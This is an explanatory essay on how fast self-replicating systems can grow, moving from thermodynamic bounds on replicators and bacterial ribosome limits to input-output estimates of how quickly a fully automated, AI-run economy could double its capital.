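Some ecologists think that natural systems generally develop towards high power rather than high efficiency. In 1922 Alfred Lotka argued that natural selection favours organisms that capture and use more of the available energy than their competitors do. In 1955 Howard Odum and Richard Pinkerton went further, claiming that systems develop towards the efficiency that maximizes power, according to *How the Second Law of Thermodynamics Has Informed Ecosystem Ecology* (Chapman, Childers and Vallino, 2016). This became known as the maximum power principle. *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics* (Hall and McWhirter, 2023), a sympathetic history, notes that Odum and Pinkerton applied it to human economies as well as to living things.

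According to the computer simulation *02 OamLab V1.10*, one of their examples was Atwood's machine, in which a falling weight lifts a lighter one over a pulley. If the two weights are nearly equal, the machine is efficient but slow. If the lifted weight is very light, it rises quickly but gains little energy. When drag makes speed proportional to the difference in weight, power is greatest if the lifted weight is half the falling one, which gives 50 per cent efficiency, as in the battery. Without drag, if the weights start from rest, power is greatest when the lifted weight is 62 per cent of the falling one.

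A trade-off between speed and efficiency does not show that organisms settle at the point of maximum power. Chapman and colleagues found no widely agreed theoretical derivation of the maximum power principle and few ecosystem studies that had tested it. *A Reappraisal of the Principle of Maximum Power* (Gianinetti, 2026) calls the principle's simplest form a truism, since whatever grows fastest on an empty Petri dish will cover more of it. Once the dish is full, an organism must also outcompete its neighbours, and the fastest grower usually does not. Forests dominate partly because trees build durable wood. *Application of Finite-Time and Control Thermodynamics to Biological Processes at Multiple Scales* (Roach, Salamon and colleagues, 2018) similarly concludes that living systems generally favour power early in development and efficiency over longer periods.

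Lotka's own claim may also differ from the later versions. *What did Lotka really say?* points out that he wrote about available energy, not energy in general, and that his principle matches theories of maximum or minimum entropy production only under strict extra conditions. These distinctions do not make the principle a reliable guide to how fast an economy can grow. If it were true, it would suggest that competition pushes industry towards speed even when that means more waste.

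### Does irreversibility keep growth slow?

Running at maximum power instead of infinitely slowly cuts the battery's efficiency from 100 to 50 per cent and the heat engine's from 62.5 to 39 per cent. A perfect converter would therefore get at most twice as much work from the same energy. This factor of two cannot explain the difference between doubling in a month and doubling in 20 years.

Avoiding waste could slow growth. The engine in the table delivers four times as much power at 39 per cent efficiency as at 60 per cent, but uses about 55 per cent more fuel per unit of work. If fuel is plentiful and takes little energy to extract, the extra power raises the bound λ ≤ p/e more than the fuel savings would.

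The formulas also give no universal maximum power. The battery's maximum is V²/4r and the heat engine's is K(√T_h − √T_c)², but thermodynamics does not determine r or K. In the bound Shiraishi and colleagues proved, Θ is proportional to the size of the engine. In the model Zhai and colleagues use, halving the coefficients that describe the losses doubles the maximum power. Engineers can change all of these quantities by adding area, thinning walls or choosing better materials.

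A square metre of steel wall one millimetre thick weighs about 8 kilograms. If heat enters an engine through this wall at 1,000 watts per degree of temperature difference, a reasonable value for water or steam, the engine's maximum power between 800 and 300 kelvins is 120 kilowatts, or 15 kilowatts per kilogram of wall. If making steel takes 20 megajoules per kilogram, the engine would need 22 minutes to deliver the energy used to make the wall. With furnace gas on one side, which might pass heat a tenth as well, it would need just under four hours. The rest of a power station weighs far more than this wall, and the energy used to make it takes much longer to recover, but the resistance to heat flow is not enough to make growth take decades.

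This reply has limits. As with chemical reactors, building more engines raises total power but leaves p/e unchanged.

Power per kilogram is hard to keep improving. Heat passes faster through a thinner wall, but a wall that is too thin fails under pressure, and the layer of slow-moving fluid beside it still resists heat flow. Pumping faster thins that layer, but doubling the flow speed takes up to eight times the pumping power and typically raises heat transfer by only about 75 per cent. A hotter source also helps, but only until the metal softens. In chemical equipment, raising the voltage cannot make the desired reaction run faster than diffusion supplies its reactants.

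The engine at 39 per cent efficiency also releases 1.6 joules of waste heat for every joule of work, compared with 0.67 joules at 60 per cent. The cooling towers and radiators needed to remove this heat add to the mass that a growing industry must reproduce, and on a large enough scale the heat would warm the planet.

Finally, trading efficiency for power works only when more energy is available to convert. An engine can burn more fuel, but a solar panel is limited to the sunlight that falls on it. For an industry that runs on sunlight, every conversion loss reduces p, and better conductors can recover only the energy the panels were losing.

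## How fast living things copy themselves, and what that shows about industry

Living things convert energy, as engines and batteries do, but they also make copies of themselves. Some bacteria double in number in 20 minutes or less. Forecasters have cited such organisms as evidence that industry could grow far faster than it does now. The strength of that evidence depends on what limits how fast the organisms reproduce.

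### England's bound

*Statistical physics of self-replication* (England, 2013) uses the second law of thermodynamics to calculate the least heat that anything must release when it copies itself.

Jeremy England, a physicist then at MIT, started from the fact that the laws governing atoms allow every process to run backwards. If a change from one exact arrangement of atoms to another releases heat Q into surroundings at temperature T, it is exp(Q/k_BT) times as likely as the reverse change. At the temperature of a living cell, k_BT is 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and releasing ten times that much heat makes the forward change about 22,000 times as likely as the reverse.

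He then compared two conditions. In condition I there is one replicator, surrounded by the ingredients for another. In condition II there are two replicators. Each condition covers a vast number of atomic arrangements, so he averaged over all the routes from I to II. If σ is the entropy production along one route, in units of k_B, then

⟨exp(−σ)⟩ = P(II → I)/P(I → II)

where the brackets mean the average and P is the probability of each change in a given time. The average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average. The average σ must therefore be at least the logarithm of P(I → II)/P(II → I).

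In a short time dt, a replicator copies itself with probability g dt, and a new copy turns back into its ingredients with probability δ dt. The dt cancels, which leaves

q/(k_BT) + Δs_int ≥ ln(g/δ)

Here q is the heat released per copy and Δs_int is the change in entropy inside the system, which includes the ingredients as well as the replicator. The left side is the total entropy production.

England's simplest example is an RNA molecule that copies itself by joining two shorter pieces. It doubles in about an hour, and water breaks the new bond with a half-life of about four years. England used this breakage in place of the true reverse reaction, which he assumed to be slower. The natural logarithm of four years divided by one hour is 10.5, and he puts the minimum heat at 7 kilocalories (29 kilojoules) per mole. The actual reaction releases about 10 kilocalories per mole. The same bond in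 DNA lasts about 30 million years, so a DNA molecule copying itself at the same speed would have to release at least 16 kilocalories per mole, more than the reaction provides.

Nobody can measure how often a cell of the gut bacterium *E. coli* reverts to the nutrients it grew from. England argued that this must be less likely than the spontaneous breaking of every peptide bond, the link between amino acids in proteins, in the cell. A cell has about 1.6 billion of these bonds, and each lasts around 600 years in water. For a cell that divides every 20 minutes, he calculated a minimum heat release of 6.7 × 10¹⁰ k_BT per division, or 42 k_BT per peptide bond. The cell actually releases about 220 k_BT per bond, a little over five times the minimum.

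The estimate is rough. A preprint of the same work, England's *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012), put the minimum at 75 k_BT per bond, and the two versions differ mainly in how they model the cell's disintegration. In both, the fall in entropy from arranging loose amino acids into a cell matters much less, at most 10 per bond.

### Why the bound hardly limits speed

Solving the inequality for the replication rate gives

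g ≤ δ exp(q/(k_BT) + Δs_int)

Doubling the copying rate g adds only ln 2, or 0.69, to the entropy that each copy must produce, and a thousandfold increase adds 6.9. The RNA molecule releases 3 kilocalories per mole more than its minimum, which by this formula would let it copy itself more than a hundred times as fast, or about twice a minute.

The *E. coli* calculation gives a similar result. In England's equations, dividing every 2 minutes raises a cell's minimum heat per division by about 12 per cent. Dividing every second raises it by less than 40 per cent, which is still about a quarter of the heat *E. coli* releases. MIT News' *How quickly can a bacterium grow* reported that bacteria could grow much faster without breaking the second law.

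We can try the same reasoning on a steel machine. Suppose the machine could turn back into its raw materials only if every iron atom reverted independently. Building it a thousand times as fast would then raise the minimum energy by 6.9 k_BT per atom, or 0.3 megajoules per kilogram, compared with the roughly 20 megajoules per kilogram that making steel already takes.

The bound is also weak because it restricts only the ratio g/δ, so a replicator that falls apart more easily can grow faster for the same heat. England suggests that this could have given RNA an advantage over DNA early in life's history. He also expects the speed of particular reactions inside the cell to limit *E. coli*'s growth far more than thermodynamics does.

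### Kolchinsky's criticism

England's general relation between heat and irreversibility has held up well. *Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015) rederived it with deterministic instead of random dynamics. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) reports that some think a generalized second law is unnecessary, because the usual accounting of entropy flows already covers open systems. This is an objection to how the result is presented more than to the result itself.

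The application to replicators is more doubtful. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that g and δ cannot both be constant rates per replicator if δ describes a return to the original ingredients. Take a molecule X that copies itself from an ingredient A:

X + A ⇌ 2X

The rate of the forward reaction is proportional to the number of X molecules. The reverse reaction requires two X molecules to meet, so its rate grows with the square of their number, and δ is not fixed.

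X might also fall apart into A by itself, at a constant rate per molecule. This route and copying both connect X with A, and the same free energy drives both, so if X forms mostly by copying, it must also revert mostly by the reverse of copying. If X reverted mostly by falling apart by itself, it would also form mostly without help from existing copies, and so would not be a replicator.

Real replicators usually decay into something other than their ingredients. Growth and decay are then separate processes, and no general law connects their rates. For example, England assumed that the true reverse of RNA copying is slower than breakage by water. But the true reverse consumes pyrophosphate, a by-product of copying, so its rate depends on how much pyrophosphate is present. According to Kolchinsky, in experiments with plenty of pyrophosphate the reaction took about a minute per RNA unit, compared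 with about four years for breakage by water.

For *E. coli*, he replaces the imaginary return to broth with the cells' actual death rate, about 5 in 10,000 per generation. The bound then requires at least 7.6 k_BT per division. A single molecule of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, releases about 20 k_BT when it splits, and the cell produces roughly 3.3 × 10¹¹ k_BT per division. The bound is correct, but it is tens of billions of times lower than what the cell produces, so it is no useful guide to how fast bacteria can grow.

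For the simple replicator X there is an exact relation between free energy and growth, which follows from the same chemistry:

net growth rate = g(1 − exp(−σ))

where σ is now the entropy production per copy and g is the rate of copying alone. At a σ of 1, the molecule grows at 63 per cent of g. At 3 it reaches 95 per cent and at 5 more than 99 per cent. Beyond that, releasing more free energy achieves almost nothing unless it also lowers the activation barrier, which is what determines g.

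Some chemical replicators do not grow exponentially. *Nonequilibrium entropic bounds for Darwinian replicators* (2017) extends England's approach to replicators that grow slower or faster than exponentially. Slower growth is common in the laboratory because a new copy tends to stick to the molecule it was copied from, which stops both from being copied. If the growth rate is proportional to the square root of the number of molecules, each doubling takes 41 per cent longer than the one before, a slowdown that has little to do with thermodynamics.

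### Ribosomes have to make ribosomes

*Fundamental limits on the rate of bacterial growth and their influence on proteomic composition* (Belliveau et al., 2021) examines what limits the growth of a bacterium with plenty of food by estimating the needs of the main processes in *E. coli*. A cell can speed up most of these processes by running more of them at once. For instance, it can take in food faster by putting more transporters in its membrane.

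*E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes, even though copying its DNA takes nearly 40. Two sets of enzymes each copy about 1,000 of the DNA's 4.6 million letters a second. Copying doesn't hold up division because the cell starts the next copy before finishing the last, so each daughter cell inherits DNA that is already partly copied.

Ribosomes are different. They are the machines that build all of the cell's proteins, including the proteins in new ribosomes. An *E. coli* ribosome contains about 7,400 amino acids and can join about 17 a second. If a fraction φ of the cell's ribosomes are building ribosomal proteins at any moment, the growth rate is

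λ = φk/L

where k is the number of amino acids joined per second and L is the number in a ribosome. This has the same form as λ ≤ p/e, with amino acids in place of joules.

A ribosome needs 7,400/17 = 435 seconds, or just over seven minutes, to join as many amino acids as it contains. If ribosomes made only more ribosomes, φ would be 1 and they would double in five minutes. A cell also needs enzymes, transporters and other components, so φ is lower. With φ at one quarter, a plausible value for fast growth, the doubling time is 20 minutes, which is about what *E. coli* achieves in rich broth. The fastest-growing bacteria known double in just under 10 minutes, within a factor of two of the five-minute limit.

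Reuveni, Ehrenberg and Paulsson (2017), in *Ribosomes are optimized for autocatalytic production*, showed that the ribosome's unusual structure helps it multiply faster. It contains more than 50 small proteins of similar size instead of a few large ones. If all 7,400 amino acids formed a single chain, a ribosome would need 435 seconds to make anything usable, and the number of ribosomes would double every 435 seconds. With small proteins, many ribosomes can make parts for the same new ribosome at once, each part taking around 8 seconds. New ribosomes then start work sooner, so the doubling time falls towards 0.693 × 435, or about 300 seconds.

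RNA makes up about two-thirds of a bacterial ribosome's weight, and cells can produce RNA much faster than protein. A ribosome of the same weight made entirely of protein would take about three times as long to copy.

The ribosome limit depends on how fast a ribosome works and how many parts it has. It still limits bacteria after billions of years of evolution, but it doesn't apply to everything that copies itself. The industrial equivalent is the time machine tools take to make more machine tools, and engineers can change both the tools and what they make.

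### Doubling times and body size

These are approximate doubling times under good conditions. The organisms near the top of the table are much smaller than those at the bottom.

| Organism | What it grows on | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens*, a marine bacterium | Rich broth | Just under 10 minutes |
| *E. coli* | Rich broth | 20 minutes |
| *E. coli* | Glucose and mineral salts | About 1 hour |
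| Fastest cyanobacteria | Light, carbon dioxide, dissolved minerals | About 2 hours |
| Fastest duckweeds | Light, carbon dioxide, dissolved minerals | 1.3 days |
| Fruit fly | Yeast and sugar | About 3 days |
| Rat | Grain and other food | About 6 weeks |
| African elephant | Plants | About 10 years |

The slower species of duckweed, a small floating plant, take more than four days to double. The figures for animals are for whole populations, so they include the time the young take to grow up.

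As a rule of thumb, the fastest rate at which a species can multiply falls with the fourth root of its body mass, so a species 10,000 times as heavy as another should take about 10 times as long to double its population. An elephant weighs about 4 × 10¹⁸ times as much as a bacterium. Applying the rule to *E. coli*'s doubling time of 20 minutes gives 1.7 years for elephants, roughly a sixth of the real figure, which is fairly close for a mass range of 18 powers of ten.

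This is partly because large animals convert less energy per kilogram, a rate that also falls roughly with the fourth root of body mass. They spend more of that energy on staying alive rather than growing, and they take longer to mature. Their tissue can grow faster than their populations. A chicken bred for meat grows from about 40 grams to 2.5 kilograms in six weeks, which is one doubling a week, but a hen does not lay until she is several months old.

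The basic inequality λ ≤ p/e shows why bacteria grow so much faster than industry. England's figures imply that *E. coli* releases about 5 megajoules of heat for each kilogram of new dry weight, and about 3,000 watts per kilogram while it grows. The energy per kilogram is similar to the rough figure for the world's human-made stock, but the bacterium's power density is nearly 200,000 times as high.

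### The argument from organisms to industry

In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of artificial intelligence, says he expects an industrial explosion once robots and AI can replace human workers. To show how fast it could be, he cites cyanobacteria that double in 12 hours (slower than the record), duckweed that doubles in a couple of days, and fruit flies that multiply a hundredfold in weeks. A hundredfold increase is between six and seven doublings, so if it took three weeks, each doubling would take about three days. He points out that a fruit fly has a body that can move and handle things, and a small nervous system to control it.

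Shulman uses organisms to show what is physically possible, and takes his estimates for machines from other evidence, such as the cost of computer chips and the energy payback time of solar panels.

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate that robot factories using today's physical technology would at first double in about a year. To estimate how fast doubling could eventually become, they look at living things. Some bacteria double within hours, but they may be too simple to build complicated machines. Fruit flies, which have brains, double in days. Rats, a more cautious comparison, take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that days or weeks is a reasonable guess for the fastest possible doubling time of robots. They also expect machines to get smaller over time, because small things are quicker to build and have more surface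 area relative to their volume for absorbing materials.

Organisms show that neither chemistry nor the second law of thermodynamics forbids complicated things from doubling in days. Duckweed does so on sunlight, air and pond water. But these growth rates do not give a doubling time for machines made of steel, copper and silicon, and the details of how organisms live matter to that comparison.

### Ready-made food

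Fruit flies, rats and *E. coli* in broth all eat things that other organisms have made, so they are rather like a factory that is supplied with finished components. The 5 megajoules per kilogram that *E. coli* releases does not include the energy already stored in its food, and dry biological matter holds around 20 megajoules per kilogram.

The table above shows roughly how much this help speeds up doubling. *E. coli* takes about three times as long to double on glucose and salts as on rich broth. Cyanobacteria, which also have to make their own sugar, take about six times as long, but doubling in two hours is still very fast.

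Duckweed is a better test, since it is large enough to see and has to collect its own energy. Suppose a layer of it has a dry weight of 30 grams per square metre and receives an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, of which it stores 3 per cent, or 6 watts. At 18 megajoules per kilogram, each square metre contains 0.54 megajoules, which it can replace in 25 hours. The shortest possible doubling time is 0.693 times that, or 17 hours. The fastest duckweeds take about 32 hours, so energy accounts for much of their speed, though the inputs are rough.

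Duckweed manages this despite poor efficiency. It stores 3 per cent of the light, so it uses 600 megajoules of sunlight for each kilogram of dry plant. A solar panel that is 20 per cent efficient could turn the same sunlight into 120 megajoules of electricity, enough to make several kilograms of steel. Duckweed's advantage is that it is so thin. An ordinary glass solar panel weighs about 10 kilograms per square metre, some 300 times the dry weight of the same area of duckweed.

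So the objection about ready-made food is strong against the comparison with rats and flies but much weaker against the one with duckweed. Even duckweed gets its materials in a convenient form, with carbon dioxide in the air and minerals already dissolved in water. It would presumably grow much more slowly if it had to extract them from solid rock, as industry does for most of its materials. Industry processes about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper. The mines, crushers and smelters add to the stock that has to reproduce itself, and each step adds delay.

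### What organisms cannot do

In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, Binder accepts that the fastest microalgae and cyanobacteria double every couple of hours. But he says nothing like them could power a real economy, because they cannot generate electricity, keep a large structure stable or move energy over long distances.

Electric eels and large trees are partial exceptions. Eels generate electricity but produce very little power, and a large tree holds up hundreds of tonnes but takes years to grow. No known organism does all three jobs on an industrial scale and doubles in days. Cells also cannot do much of the high-temperature work that industry depends on, because their proteins break down well below the melting point of any structural metal.

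This objection means that the two-hour doubling time of cyanobacteria can't be used to forecast industrial growth. It does not imply that industry must grow slowly, and Binder himself argues that a specially designed solar power system could reproduce itself in weeks. He bases this estimate on the weight of the equipment and the energy needed to make it, without relying on biology.

Using rats and flies, as Forethought's analysis does, doesn't solve the problem either, because it selects organisms by whether they have brains. In an economy with abundant AI, intelligence would be the easiest part to supply, and the AI need not be inside the replicating machine. Industry needs machines that can make steel, motors and chips, and rats are no better at that than bacteria.

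A cell also has a much simpler manufacturing system than an economy. *E. coli* makes several thousand kinds of protein, but it makes them all on the same type of ribosome from the same 20 amino acids. Making a different protein requires only a different strand of RNA. A chip factory and a steel mill have hardly any equipment in common, and each needs products from many other factories. A growing economy has to expand all of these factories together. General-purpose robots could narrow this difference, since the same robot can do many jobs, but they could not replace specialized equipment such as a blast furnace.

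On the other hand, organisms have to do things that factories can avoid. A rat has to find food, stay warm, fight infections and escape predators, all while carrying its own digestive and reproductive systems. An excavator does not need to refine its own diesel or contain the workshop that builds more excavators. Evolution has also often favoured saving energy over growing as fast as possible, so the growth rates of organisms are not necessarily an upper limit for specialised machines.

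### What happens when small things pile up

The claim that smaller means faster is true for a single cell in open water. A bacterium one micrometre across has six million square metres of surface for every cubic metre of volume, so food reaches it and heat leaves it easily.

That advantage disappears in a dense pile. By England's figures for *E. coli*, a solid mass of cells growing at full speed would consume around 1.5 moles of oxygen per cubic metre per second, a rate comparable to that of an industrial reactor. Water in contact with air holds only about 0.2 moles of oxygen per cubic metre. With a diffusion coefficient of 2 × 10⁻⁹ square metres per second, the formula used for catalyst pellets gives an oxygen penetration depth of about 16 micrometres, so cells more than about 16 layers down would get almost no oxygen.

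Even if oxygen could reach every cell, a slab one centimetre thick would overheat. It would give off nearly a megawatt of heat per cubic metre, and even with both faces cooled, its middle would be almost 20 degrees hotter than its surface, so the cells there would die. Bacteria therefore need to be spread through a much larger volume of liquid to grow fast, and dense fermenters need vigorous stirring, aeration and cooling. Crowding also slows duckweed once it covers the pond, because new plants have to grow in the shade of the old ones.

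Small machines would face this limit too, because it depends on the surface of the whole system, and the system's shape affects that surface more than the size of its units does. Large equipment can also be flat, as solar farms are. Shrinking the units may still help, but if machines followed the fourth-root rule, making them 10,000 times lighter would make them double only about 10 times as fast, and only while they had room to spread out.

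Industry as a whole is still some way from running out of room. If the 1.1 trillion tonnes of human-made mass were spread evenly over the Earth's surface, it would form a layer roughly a millimetre thick, weighing about 2 kilograms per square metre. Ten more doublings would make the layer a metre thick. Crowding on that scale would limit industry's growth, much as the edge of the pond limits duckweed.

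## How fast a fully automated economy could reproduce its own capital

Governments record what every industry buys from every other industry. From these records we can calculate how fast a set of industries could grow if it used all its output to expand. This is better evidence of how fast steel mills and chip factories could multiply than the growth of organisms such as duckweed, which double in days.

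### The von Neumann growth rate

In the 1930s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output and keeps its production methods the same. Economists call this the von Neumann growth rate.

Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines, and needs no workers. Each machine in a steelworks makes 20 tonnes of steel a year, and each machine in a machine factory uses 20 tonnes a year to build two new machines. With 100 machines, growth is fastest with 50 in each place. The factory then builds 100 machines a year, one for each existing machine, so the growth rate λ is 1 per year. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, λ falls to 0.9 and the economy doubles in about nine months.

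Other arrangements start more slowly. With 80 machines in the steelworks and 20 in the factory, the economy builds only 40 machines a year and steel piles up. With 20 in the steelworks and 80 in the factory, it also builds 40, because the factory runs short of steel. In both cases, the economy can eventually reach the full growth rate if new machines go where they are scarce.

For many industries the same bookkeeping becomes a matrix equation:

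x = Ax + Dx + λBx

Here x lists the yearly output of each industry. Ax is what the industries use up, such as the steel in the machines, and Dx replaces worn-out equipment. B gives the equipment and buildings that each industry needs per unit of yearly output, so λBx is what the industries must add to grow at the rate λ. If all the industries depend on one another, only one λ, the von Neumann growth rate, balances the equation with every output positive. The x that goes with it is the best mix of industries.

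This calculation gives a tighter limit than the inequality λ ≤ p/e because it counts everything industries buy from one another, not just energy. But the limit holds only for the production methods in the tables.

### Replacing the workers in 398 industries

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, calculated the rate for the United States in the first part of the 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He divided the government's 2017 tables into 398 industries and added data on each industry's equipment, buildings and wear. He also included the roads, water systems and public power supply that industries share. His calculation assumes that every production method stays as it was in 2017, except that robots and computers do all the work.

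Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and works nearly around the clock. At $30 an hour it does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so it earns back its cost in six weeks. Data centres supply the intelligence for both robots and office work. Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second are probably enough to match a human brain. On that estimate, a server with eight AI chips could replace about 130 workers, whose pay at $70,000 each would come to $9 million a year. The server costs $425,000, including its share of the building and cooling.

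The table gives λ per year for four levels of equipment use.

| How much plants run | Free labour | Robots and computing at expected cost | Robots and computing at ten times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| At full capacity in present shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Day and night, with realistic downtime | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the week, no downtime | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

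Binder expects an automated economy to operate between the last two rows. His central case is the day-and-night row, where λ is 0.788 and the economy doubles in ten and a half months. If equipment wore out in proportion to its use, λ in that row would be about 0.025 lower.

This is several times the 0.17 derived from conservation of energy for the world's human-made stock, but it applies to a very different economy. In Binder's fastest-growing mix, construction makes up 20 per cent of output instead of 5, machinery makes up 17 per cent instead of 1, and most consumer goods and services disappear.

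Making robots takes only 1.4 per cent of output in this mix, and running data centres 0.5 per cent, which is why replacing workers slows growth so little. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, an essay for general readers, claims that even a tenfold rise in these costs would not affect growth significantly. That seems too strong, since by his own figures such a rise would cut λ by about two-fifths and lengthen the doubling time to 18 months. Computing could also cost more than ten times the central estimate, because Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing power needed to match the brain spans four orders of magnitude.

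The result does not depend much on using American data. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, using coarser tables and assuming free labour, gives rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. That range excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose high figures Binder attributes to profit-shifting and poor data.

### Poorer ores and cleaner power

Fast growth would quickly use up the best mineral deposits. Copper ore contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent now. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital would take about as much copper as has been mined so far. Binder estimates that miners would then have to work ores with 0.37 per cent copper and need 40 per cent more capital for each tonne.

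Over the first several doublings, Binder expects poorer ores to lower λ by only about 0.02 across all metals, mostly because industry uses far more iron than copper and iron ore is plentiful. By the time the economy is ten times its present size, the poorest copper ores in use would contain about 0.15 per cent copper. Below roughly 0.1 per cent, copper no longer forms minerals of its own, and extracting it takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. An economy that doubled every year would grow tenfold in under three and a half years. It would probably have to replace much of its copper with aluminium, which conducts 61 per cent as well for the same thickness of wire and weighs much less. Binder wrote the appendix behind these estimates with heavy help from AI and calls it less polished than his main text.

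Building a second copy of today's capital with present methods would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels of oil, and about 1,500 billion remain. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would do catastrophic damage to the climate.

If the economy ran on electricity instead, λ would be 0.45 with solar panels and batteries or 0.50 with nuclear power, at the costs forecasters project for 2030. The economy would then double in about a year and a half. The solar figure probably overstates how fast an economy of round-the-clock factories could grow, because it includes only four hours of battery storage, too little for a single night.

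### What waiting costs

The rates so far leave out the lag between committing an input and getting the first output that it makes possible.

Suppose a builder puts steel into a factory that will open after a time τ. The builder could instead have put it into capital that started work immediately. In an economy growing at the rate λ, that capital would have grown by a factor of exp(λτ) by the time the factory opened, if all its output were reinvested. An input needed a time τ before opening therefore costs exp(λτ) times as much as the same input needed on opening day.

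For a factory that takes two years to build, at λ = 0.8, this factor is exp(1.6), or about 5. It applies in full only to the concrete and steel that go in at the start. If the builder commits inputs evenly over the two years, the average factor is

(exp(λτ) − 1)/(λτ)

which is 2.5. At a real interest rate of 5 per cent a year, even the earliest inputs cost only about 10 per cent extra, so builders today have much less reason to hurry.

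With a six-month build, the factor is 1.5 for the earliest inputs and 1.2 on average. Binder says Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, while most factories take one to two years. But Tesla could order the equipment from an existing industry, and it delivered the first Shanghai cars almost a year after breaking ground, so six months may be optimistic for the whole lag.

Such delays also lower λ, which in turn makes waiting less costly. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows how this settles in an economy with a single product. If each unit of capital makes a units of new capital a year, and new capital starts work after a time τ, then

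λ = a exp(−λτ)

When a is 0.8, a lag of three months lowers λ to 0.68, a lag of six months lowers it to 0.59, and a lag of two years lowers it to 0.38. Even with a two-year lag on everything, the economy would double in 22 months.

Lags matter much more for forecasts of doubling within weeks. With a two-year lag, making capital ten times as productive (a = 8) raises λ only from 0.38 to about 1.03. Better machines cannot make growth much faster than that unless construction speeds up too.

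### Consumption and the shift to heavy industry

People would also want to consume some of the output. Binder estimates in his essay that Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. By his figures, an automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months.

The next table adds each complication to the ones before it and assumes plants run day and night. The last row uses a standard economic model in which people weigh consumption now against more consumption later.

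| What the calculation includes | λ per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Twice the capital for mining, oil and gas | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Lags of one month for equipment and six for buildings | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

Consumption makes the largest difference, and physics does not determine it. Binder argues that competition would keep consumption low. If two countries start out equal and can grow at 0.8 a year, then after two years the one that reinvests everything will produce about twice as much as the one that reinvests half.

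These are growth rates for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy is more like the steel-and-machine economy with most of its machines in the wrong place. Suppose investors put a fixed amount I each year into a new automated sector, which also reinvests all its own output. Its capital K grows as

dK/dt = λK + I, and so K = (I/λ)(exp(λt) − 1)

If λ is 0.6, the existing economy's capital is worth two years of output and I is 10 per cent of yearly output, the new sector catches up with the old economy in just over four years. If I is only 1 per cent, it takes eight years. A tenfold cut in investment delays this by less than four years because the new sector soon supplies most of its own growth.

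Binder also modelled this shift with 71 industries, keeping consumption at or above its present level. In his results, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. It grows more slowly than most industries because it is already large and needs a lot of capital. The number of robots grows from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. Physical goods would become more expensive at first, as investors outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers.

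### Changing the production methods

Companies chose their 2017 methods when labour was expensive and interest rates were low. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets them switch to other methods that exist now or existed in the past. He also estimates a separate lag for each industry, assuming that builders match the fastest times on record and don't have to wait for permits. This gives a starting λ of 0.68.

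Removing things that only human workers need, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs, raises λ to 0.88. Binder is more confident of this change than of his others. Bringing average factories closer to the best ones would raise λ a little further. Industries could also use more labour and less machinery, since robots would make labour cheap.

Equipment could also be made cheaper and less durable. If an economy doubles every year, a machine that lasts 30 years ends its life in an economy a billion times as large, where its output hardly matters. It would be better to spend less on durability and use the capital saved to build another machine. With all these changes, λ reaches 1.28 to 1.41.

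Binder then applied the same calculation to American tables going back to 1947 and found that the von Neumann growth rate has more than halved since then. Companies replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also increased the capital needed per unit of output. Old methods could therefore suit an economy with plenty of robots. He identified 97 industries whose products are comparable across the decades and let each use the cheapest method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017. Combined with most of the other changes, this gives a λ of 1.69 to 1.84.

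Binder's central estimate is 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. It is less certain than his estimate for present methods. The highest figures depend on how much cheaper each kind of equipment could become, and he got those limits from the AI model Claude, without measurements to support them. He also did not recalculate how quickly the older methods would deplete ores and fuels. The fourth part of the series covers new technology.

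### Other estimates of the first doubling

Davidson and Hadshar's 2025 estimate for robot factories was also about a year. They divide an industrial explosion into stages, starting with AI that directs human workers. Better instructions might double what each worker produces, better management might triple what firms produce, and office workers moving to manual jobs might double the manual workforce. Forethought suggests that these changes together could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the human workers and build more robot factories. In the last stage, which they call nanotechnology, very small machines would build almost anything that physics allows.

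Davidson and Hadshar's one-year figure for robot factories comes mainly from comparing what factories produce in a year with what they are worth. According to Forethought, American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it could replace that capital in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect better management by AI to shorten this time. They credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the method, so the agreement between their figure and Binder's is not independent confirmation.

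They also asked how soon a robot could pay for itself. A robot working day and night at twice the average worker's productivity might do $240,000 of work a year and cost $100,000 to make, so it would pay for itself in five months. But that cost includes only the use of existing factory space, and a rapidly growing robot industry would have to build new factories. After allowing for this and for cheaper labour in making the robots, they again arrived at about a year. They gave this method less weight, and elsewhere in the same research note they put the first doubling time at "a few years".

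They expect growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper, because halving the cost of making a robot doubles the growth rate. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, they expect the cost to halve after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Their estimate for the economy as a whole is three doublings.

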